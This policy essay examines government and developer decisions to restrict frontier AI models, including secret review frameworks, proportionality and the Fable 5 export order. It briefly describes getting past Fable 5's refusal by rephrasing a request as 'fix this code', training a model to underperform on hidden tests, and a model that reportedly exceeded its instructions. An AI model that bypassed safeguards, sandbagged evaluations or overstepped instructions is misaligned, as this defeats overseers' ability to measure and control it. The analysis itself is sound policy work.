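Some argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the harm while the AI company earns the revenue. Companies could set provisional thresholds until regulators set official ones.

A public limit on risk will not help much if the company supplies the risk estimate, since the company can produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. A regulator may still need staff who can make their own estimate.

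### How developers decide who gets access

Once a model passes the threshold at which it is too dangerous for general release, its developer still has to decide who may use it and how. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that developers' procedures for this were "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's framework, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trusting them. Anthropic's was a partial exception because it called for tiered access controls. The paper is a short argument based on published frameworks, so it can't show how careful the companies' private discussions were.

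Kembery and Reed propose that each developer publish a "responsible access policy". The developer would test what a model can do under each style of access, assess each group of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. A grid would show the results for each group, such as auditors or the general public, under each style of access, such as chat, fine-tuning or downloadable weights. For example, a model might be suitable for public chat but not public fine-tuning.

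By 2026, developers had improved their evidence more than their procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed test results when they restricted models, but critics found no published criteria for who received GPT-5.6 first. The two companies also made opposite decisions about GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, although the models had similar scores on AISI's tests. Different safeguards may justify the different decisions, but outsiders can't check this without a published grid for each model.

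### The burden of proof

Most risk estimates will remain uncertain, so the decision to restrict a model depends heavily on who has to prove their case. On one view, a government should restrict a model only after someone has demonstrated that it adds risk, because people who lose a useful tool deserve more than speculation, and a developer can never prove that no one will find a harmful use. NTIA's 2024 report on open weights came close to this position.

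The weakness of this rule is that a study may find no harm only because it was weak. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for much higher success rates than they saw. They later calculated that at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. A government that waited for a statistically significant result from such a trial would miss a real doubling almost two times in three.

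Others argue that governments should act before they have proof when the harm would be irreversible. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse, and Kembery and Reed want developers to be especially cautious about releasing weights. Without limits, this view would justify blocking almost anything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies before a model helps researchers find a treatment.

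Another invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Assessors think a model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and a 90% chance of being harmless. Its release would bring $200 million in benefits. A three-month study would determine whether the model is harmful, but would cost $20 million, including the cost of the delay. If the company instead offered the model from its own servers, it could withdraw a dangerous model after $100 million of harm and before any significant benefit.

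| Choice | Calculation | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $200 million − 10% × $1 billion | $100 million |
| Study first, then publish if harmless | 90% × $200 million − $20 million | $160 million |
| Offer a hosted model now, withdraw if dangerous | 90% × $200 million − 10% × $100 million | $170 million |

Nobody has demonstrated that this model is dangerous, and it probably isn't. Publishing the weights immediately has a positive expected value, but studying the model first has an expected value $60 million higher, because the company could not recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous. For the hosted model, going ahead is slightly better than waiting, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before restricting it.

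Waiting for a study has no advantage if the study can't answer the question. A three-month trial as inconclusive as the one in biology would cost $20 million and leave the company with the same choice. Officials who want to delay a release should therefore say what evidence they expect, when they expect it, and which result would let the release go ahead.

The two sides can also share the burden of proof according to what each knows. Before publishing weights, a developer could have to show how its model performed on dangerous tasks compared with models already available. To keep blocking the release, a government could then have to show that some attackers want such a model and lack a substitute, which its intelligence agencies are better placed to find out than the developer.

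## What is published and what is kept secret

Outsiders can check a risk assessment only if they can read it, or at least the criteria and reasons behind the decision. Developers of frontier models publish long reports about them, partly because state and European rules now require it. The US government publishes much less about its part in access decisions, and since August 2026 it has declined to release the rules of its pre-release review.

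### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

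The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as a review before public release. If the government received a model on 1 March, partners might get it on 31 March, and the public would have to wait until the partners' preview ended. The order puts no limit on that preview. The tests measure only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would apparently fall outside the definition.

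Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause doesn't remove officials' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls ten days later. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme through this order anyway, because it would have needed an existing or new statute.

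Some critics think the order still works as a licensing scheme. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, both point to the Fable order and the limited preview of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but it would be hard to discover under secret rules.

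### The framework finished in August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official confirmed the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents or say who had seen it. Many people had expected to read the framework, because the order makes the benchmarking secret but not the framework itself. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

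Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. According to Axios, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Semafor reported before the meeting that the same three companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if officials changed the draft after the companies commented.

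*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from these talks. A company that missed the briefing would not know the terms when it had to decide whether to take part, while its larger rivals could prepare their models and security arrangements for the review.

Public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's staff may face limits on using it. If the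 reports are right, these limits would restrict a developer's internal use of its model, which most proposals for regulating AI do not restrict.

Open-weight models are apparently outside the framework, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding them. Nolan found that people in the industry disagreed about who benefits from the exclusion. Developers of open models avoid a month's review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved.

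On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). They also wanted a public process set out in statute, according to MeriTalk. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise, argued that Congress needed to see the framework to legislate.

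Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI review to banking supervision, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation and customers know that their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the framework, but it also supports some secrecy. US bank supervisors publish their rules but generally keep examination reports on individual banks confidential, because a bad report could start a run.

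### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. This law entitles anyone to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 1 September the group sued four agencies that had produced no documents. In its *Complaint* (2026), it asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the scheme, but not for the classified tests or thresholds.

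Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that delay would defeat the purpose of the request. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so by the end of an ordinary lawsuit officials would have applied the framework to several models without the public knowing how. It adds that two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors could not see the rules that might delay those companies' products. Protect Democracy wanted the court to order disclosure by 30 September (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*).

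According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. A second record, also seven pages, is a draft executive order on AI security from May, which the government identified as its record on the scheme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI developers, almost all emails, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government treats those names as confidential because they come from customer lists that companies submitted.

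The messages run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September. In July a White House official denied that developers needed permission to release a model. Messages clearing particular partners fit Sam Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval better than they fit the idea that officials only gave advice, but they don't prove that OpenAI had to wait for clearance.

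The government's reasons for withholding the framework are open to challenge. The government relies on a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information, but the official's remark in August suggests the framework was unclassified, unless somebody classified it later. The government also cites a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats, but that law mainly concerns information that companies give the government, and officials wrote the framework.

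Another exemption protects advice within government, so that officials can speak frankly before they decide. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use it to hide the final policies they apply. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely. Another judge held in 2024 that a related part of the Act exists to prevent "secret law" (American Society of Access Professionals, 2025). The government appealed that ruling.

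The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't law, because nobody has to follow it. Protect Democracy's case is therefore stronger if the framework binds companies in practice. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no ruling or published framework had come to light by early December.

### What developers publish

System cards remain the main public evidence about most new frontier models. The developer largely decides which tests to describe and how much detail to give. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 added Risk Reports, published every three to six months. These explain how its models' abilities, the main threats and its safeguards relate to each other, and give an overall judgement of the remaining risk. Anthropic may redact the public version, but for some reports its policy requires outside reviewers, who see a version with few or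 no redactions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this disclosure compulsory. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. This summary can go in a system card. If they redact anything, they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as security allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

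No official has to approve a report under California's SB 53. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

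The EU gets more information than either state but doesn't necessarily make it public. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a model report that justifies releasing the model and explains the remaining safety margin. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reading these samples helps officials notice when a low score came from a badly designed test.

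| Document | What the public can read | What the developer may leave out | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model | Whatever the developer chooses, beyond legal minimums | Outside testers, if the developer invites them |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The company's overall judgement of risk, with its reasoning | Sensitive details | Outside reviewers, in some cases |
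| SB 53 reports | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Trade secrets; details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | California's attorney general, after publication |
| RAISE Act reports | Much the same as in California | Similar categories | A new state office and the attorney general |
| EU model reports | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Commercially sensitive details and anything that weakens safeguards | The AI Office, which receives the full report |

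These rules mostly apply when a developer releases a model, so the public learns least about models it cannot use. When OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not have to publish a report on the model. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public has no right to see them. The company's announcement may be the only public explanation of why a model is unavailable.

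### Outside auditors

In most of these documents, a developer judges its own model. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Illinois SB 315 addresses outside auditing.

An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a careless company that set itself easy rules. To judge whether the rules are strict enough, the auditor needs a standard that the company did not write. The auditor also needs access to unreleased models and raw test results, and some protection from being dropped after an unfavourable report.

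The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, includes audits but mostly leaves open what will be published. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audit reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

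On 3 December administration officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies must have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance (CNA).

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply. This may be harmless if the auditors help draft the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. Under the announced terms, the audit reports go to the company's board, with no mention of publication. Publishing a summary of each report, with the auditor's name and main criticisms, would at least let outsiders see whether the company fixed what the auditor found.

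### The case for secrecy

A detailed assessment of a dangerous model can help people misuse it. Instructions for getting past a filter work for criminals as well as testers, and a report showing which steps of making a virus the model explained best would save an attacker time. These are good reasons to withhold such details, but they don't usually apply to an assessment's conclusions. When the UK's AI Security Institute reported how quickly its testers had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, readers learned how strong the safeguards were without learning how to break them.

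Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as their training methods and data. If publication let rivals copy expensive research, companies would have less reason to do it or to tell a regulator about it. But an assessment rarely needs such details. Readers need to know, for example, that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, but they can judge that result without knowing how the company trained the model. A company may also call a result confidential only because it is embarrassing, so an outsider should be able to check the company's redactions.

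Secrecy also prevents developers from preparing a model for the test, which gives agencies a strong case for hiding the tasks. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes 12 of 20 hacking tasks. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail nine of them, which would keep the score at 11 or below and leave its other hacking skills intact.

There is less reason to keep the threshold itself secret. If officials revealed, for example, that a model is restricted once it completes 12 of 20 tasks that each take an expert about a day, the public would know how strict the rule was. Developers might then aim for a score of 11. That would do little harm if the tasks represented the real danger well, but more if models could do as much damage with skills the test missed. Testers can reduce this problem by changing the tasks regularly. Hostile governments may also learn something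 from a public threshold about which attacks American agencies fear, though they would learn much less from a general description than from the test.

The government could let cleared reviewers, such as members of the congressional intelligence committees or independent specialists with security clearance, see all the evidence that must stay secret. The reviewers could then publish a short verdict on whether that evidence supports the decision. Citizens would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters who appoints them. Sharing the evidence also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Reviewers could read the evidence in a secure room to avoid making more copies.

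Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and this works well. An agency could likewise delay publishing an assessment, but publish a cryptographic hash of the full document at the start of the delay. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. When the agency released the document, readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it to make the decision look better.

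Delaying publication is less useful for biology, because instructions for making a pathogen can remain dangerous for decades. It also does not help people challenging a short restriction. A report published 90 days after the Fable order would have appeared more than two months after the order ended, though it could still have guided the next decision.

These arguments give little support to withholding the procedure, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal basis. The government has already described the framework to some of the companies with most to gain from exploiting it. In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

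### How the FDA publishes drug reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and publishes its reasoning even though the applications contain trade secrets. By law, the FDA must post its staff's reviews within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. It must also post a summary of the main issues, including any disagreements among reviewers or between the FDA and the company, and how officials resolved them. Before publishing, the FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as manufacturing methods.

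FDA managers can overrule a scientific reviewer but may not alter the finished review. When the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, the published file showed that its own statistical reviewers had found the evidence of benefit insufficient. The drug remained legal to sell, but doctors and insurers could take this finding into account. A similar rule for AI would let the public see when the Commerce Secretary had overruled CAISI's specialists.

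For a long time the FDA published far less when it turned a drug down, and left companies to describe the refusals. In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. The press releases included only 14% of the statements in the letters. The FDA began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025.

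The finding raises a concern about access restrictions because readers could not check whether Anthropic's account of the Fable order matched the letter.

The FDA's methods won't transfer completely to AI. Its standard review takes about ten months, while officials may have only days to decide whether to restrict a model. An AI assessment will also need heavier redactions, because it could help someone hurt people in a way that drug trial results don't. The FDA's fixed deadline, protected staff reviews and narrow list of what officials may redact are still useful.

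### A minimum published assessment

The table lists what a government or company could publish when it restricts access to a frontier model. An item counts as contested if a government or developer has recently withheld it, or if specialists disagree about whether anyone can produce it reliably.

| What to publish | What could stay secret | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, who made it and under what power | Legal advice given before the decision | Yes. The US government is withholding its record on the framework's legal authority |
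| The harm feared and who might cause it | Intelligence sources and methods of attack | Little, in general terms |
| Who tested the model, for how long and with which safeguards on | Test tasks and working bypasses | Little. Many system cards already include this |
| Results, number of attempts and comparison with available models | Results that would direct attackers to a particular weakness | Partly. Developers choose which comparisons to print |
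| The threshold and the reason for it | Details that would let developers train for the test | Yes. Companies publish their thresholds, but the federal one is classified |
| Estimated harm prevented and benefits lost | Confidential business figures | Yes. Such estimates are often unreliable |
| Criteria for access and the number of approved users | Names of vulnerable organisations | Yes. The federal criteria and names are secret |
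| Disagreements among testers | Testers' names, if they face threats | Yes. Officials may want privacy for frank advice |
| A list of redactions, with the reason for each | The redacted text | Little. SB 53 already requires something similar |

It is hard to decide whether to publish the names of organisations that have access. A full list of hospitals with access to a defensive model would also reveal which hospitals lack it, and attackers might target those. But if the list is secret, the public can't tell whether officials favoured their friends. The government could publish the criteria and the number of approved organisations in each sector, tell each rejected applicant why it failed, and let a reviewer with security clearance check the names for favouritism.

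Estimates of harm and lost benefits are contested because a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Officials could publish a range and show which assumption affects it most. If they can't produce even a rough range, they could say so, and readers would know that the decision is based more on caution than on measured risk.

An assessment of this kind for the Fable order could have fitted on two pages. It would have reported that a company had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, how often government testers had reproduced it, what the model then did, and whether other public models could do the same. Officials could have kept the technique secret. If they were also worried about a China-linked group using Mythos, they could have mentioned a suspected foreign user without revealing how they knew.

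## Limiting a restriction to what is necessary

A published risk assessment can show that a model is dangerous enough to justify some restriction, but it doesn't settle which one. The options range from repairing one filter to switching off a model worldwide. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere judge such choices with a proportionality test. Under this test, a restriction must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, be the mildest means that works, and do less damage than it prevents.

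### How the test works

Suppose a town closes the road outside a school all day after a speeding car injures a child. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, and the closure helps by keeping cars away from the gate. It may still fail the third step, necessity, because the town could close the road just when children arrive and leave. If only an all-day closure would work, the town would have to weigh the injuries the closure prevents against the harm it causes, such as slower ambulances.

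US courts apply a related test, the least restrictive means, when the government burdens certain rights such as free speech. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that led most cable companies to show sexually explicit channels only at night, so that children would not glimpse badly scrambled pictures. The companies could instead block a channel for any household that asked, and the government had not proved that this would fail. Export controls rarely face such a strict test in court, but Congress could write one into a law on AI models.

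The third step is more useful if it compares the extra protection from a stricter measure with the extra burden it imposes. If a milder measure counted only when it worked exactly as well, almost any total ban would pass. An all-day closure, for example, protects slightly more children than a part-time one, because some arrive late. But if the part-time closure would prevent 95% of the injuries, the town has to justify the additional hours by the remaining 5%.

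### Measures from mildest to most severe

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a specific weakness | Repeated use of one known bypass | Staff time; more harmless requests blocked | Few people, mostly programmers whose requests look suspicious |
| Monitor use | Continued misuse, once the developer notices it | Users' privacy | People who can't share confidential data |
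| Limit one capability | Most misuse of that capability | Legitimate work of the same kind | Defenders and researchers who need the capability |
| Verify users | Anonymous misuse; use by banned people | Privacy and delay | People without accepted documents, or who need anonymity |
| Delay or stage the release | Harm during the delay | Postponed benefits | Everyone outside the early group, for a time |
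| Restrict to vetted users | Misuse by anyone who fails the vetting | Most of the model's benefits | Small firms, independent researchers, often foreigners |
| Withdraw the model | All use through the developer's service | Sudden disruption of work that depends on it | Everyone, including defenders |
| Forbid weight release | Copies that nobody can monitor or recall | Private use, independent study, competition | Researchers who need the model's internals; people who can't use a hosted service |

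The order is approximate. A permanent limit on hacking abilities may hinder a security researcher more than a month's delay would. A ban on publishing weights comes last because it rules out a whole form of access, but someone who can use the same model through a website may hardly notice the ban.

Developers can also combine measures. Anthropic used filters to limit Fable 5's hacking abilities and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. It acknowledged that keeping the data had "real costs" for its relations with customers. When its improved filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so users still get some help if the block was a mistake.

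Vetting is much harder on defenders. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, told critics of the June order that most defenders would lack access to Mythos even without the order, because Project Glasswing was so exclusive.

### The Fable 5 order

The government's best argument starts with the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Amazon, a partner both sides trusted, had found a way past them. White House adviser David Sacks claimed that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to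 ...".

On this account, officials had already tried a milder step by asking Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and they could not know within a day what else the technique might unlock. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything and said the company had received no details.

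Keeping a hacking tool from Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a legitimate aim, and Mayer Brown considers the concern to have a factual basis in the models' reported abilities. Some critics suspected that officials also wanted to punish Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth strengthened that suspicion when he celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, though another department had issued the order.

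The order also helped to achieve its stated aim, since no foreign agency could use a model that was switched off, but it is less clear how much it helped. When Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, Amazon's researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. If the researchers' technique got nothing else out of Fable 5, the order deprived an intelligence agency of very little.

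The order is weakest on necessity. Lutnick could have let the American organisations that Anthropic had already vetted keep Mythos 5. Two weeks later he restored access for many of them, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, without explaining what had changed. Anthropic's foreign staff should probably have been exempt from the start. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that controls covering such employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

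Anthropic could probably have sent all of Fable 5's coding requests to an older model while it trained a better filter. Programmers would have lost the new model, but everyone else could have kept it. An export licence can carry conditions, so officials could have made continued access depend on Anthropic's cooperation, even if, as they say, they had already sought it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things an export order might cover: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of it at all. An order covering dangerous answers would have closely matched the government's fear. He points out that a ban on all foreign use also requires showing that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Mayer Brown suggests another tailored approach, in which the Commerce Department would publish technical criteria for controlled models so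 that every developer knew which abilities worried the department.

The final step weighs the harm that the order prevented against the harm it caused. Officials never published an estimate of the harm prevented. On the harm caused, Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign the experts' letter, thought the worry about bypasses was real but that cutting off access so abruptly would create "chaos". The Chinese company Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 model the next day and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American AI.

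However, the outage lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The Next Web notes that some executives who signed the letter had spent April warning about the dangers of Mythos. Officials could fairly ask them why they thought a way to bypass a similar model's safeguards mattered so little in June.

On the public evidence, limiting Fable 5's coding functions for a few days would have been a defensible precaution, but banning both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide was excessive. Secret evidence that a Chinese group was using Mythos could justify a stricter order against Mythos 5, but it would be a much weaker reason to take Fable 5 away from everyone.

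A shared scale for the severity of bypasses might have narrowed the dispute. After the order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it.

The overall rating would depend on how officials combine the scores. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and a bypass gets 0 for added ability, 1 for range, 3 for ease of use and 3 for ease of discovery. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks fairly serious. Multiplying them gives 0, which makes more sense, because a bypass that adds nothing to what existing tools can do is harmless however easy it is to use or discover.

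### Limiting one capability

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra in September was much narrower than the Fable order. It blocked only advanced hacking requests, so it did not affect the large majority of users, who had no interest in hacking. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on the same principle, though, and the June dispute was partly about whether such a limit would hold.

A limit on using a model for hacking works only if a filter can tell attackers' requests from defenders' requests, which often look alike. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass of the filter will usually unlock only harmless tasks. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

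A filter broad enough to catch most attacks will also block some honest users. Suppose one coding request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the others. It will block about 20 honest requests for each attack it stops. Security researchers will be blocked more often than other honest users, because their normal work looks most like an attack. A developer can reduce these errors by verifying researchers and relaxing the filter for them, as OpenAI planned to do through its Daybreak programme.

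GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly exceeded its instructions in internal tests. Filtering users' requests is a poor remedy for this, because the danger does not depend on a user asking for something harmful. Shelving the model's release was harsher than the limit on GPT-6 Astra, but for the same reason it is easier to defend as necessary.

### Open weights and the July letters

Most of the milder measures require the developer to run the model, so publishing the weights rules them out. A government that prefers a mild measure therefore has to choose one before the release.

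The question became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of American frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them.

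Technology companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it attracted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. The companies conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still opposed prohibition. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can also suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

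The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favoured protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but for released model weights it could mean waiting until the harm has happened and the copies have spread. The Decoder notes that most of the signatories also had a business interest in open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them.

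Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although according to the New York Times report, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Amodei also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. If the aim is to prevent attacks, such a ban fails the second step of the proportionality test. It might serve a different aim, such as keeping hidden flaws out of American products.

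Amodei called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but accepted that less capable ones could be exempt. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

The two sides agree more than their public argument suggested. The companies praised rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wanted tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. Neither side said what should happen when a test finds a serious danger before anyone has been hurt. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's security concerns credible but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

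### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes an intermediate approach in which developers open a model further as they demonstrate that it is safe. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without getting the weights. *Beyond the Binary* also notes that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

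Most of the milder measures still work in a sandbox because the model stays on machines that someone controls. Verified downloads are riskier because a single leak makes a limited release public. Developers could reduce the damage from a leak by keeping a model in the sandbox until similar open models exist before allowing downloads, since attackers would then gain little they could not already download.

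### Whether other models make a restriction pointless

Restricting a model does not hinder an attacker who already has an equally good one. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, so most restrictions probably delay attackers by a few months at best. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

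A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose that vetted security teams with access to a new model can repair 15% of the remaining serious flaws in hospital software each month. After four months they will have repaired 48% of the original flaws, and after seven months 68%. When attackers obtain an equivalent open model, they will find far fewer flaws to exploit.

If the government withdraws the model from everyone, defenders spend those months with older tools, and most of the lead is wasted. Glasswing therefore made better use of the time than the Fable order did, even though Glasswing also excluded many people who could have helped.

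Whether two models are equivalent depends on the task. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, which is good evidence that this exploit was unremarkable, but a broader bypass of Fable 5 could have released abilities that Haiku lacks. Officials should test a substitute model on the attack they fear before they rely on it or dismiss it.

Honest users also switch models, which sometimes harms them. According to The Next Web, organisations using Zhipu's hosted service would expose their data to the Chinese government, because Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies. A restriction on an American model could therefore push a hospital towards a riskier supplier without stopping a determined attacker, who can download another model.

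*Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues that before blocking a release, a government should need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country. Blocking only an American company's release would achieve almost nothing if a Chinese company were about to publish equally capable weights the same week, but it could give defenders six months if the Chinese model were six months away.

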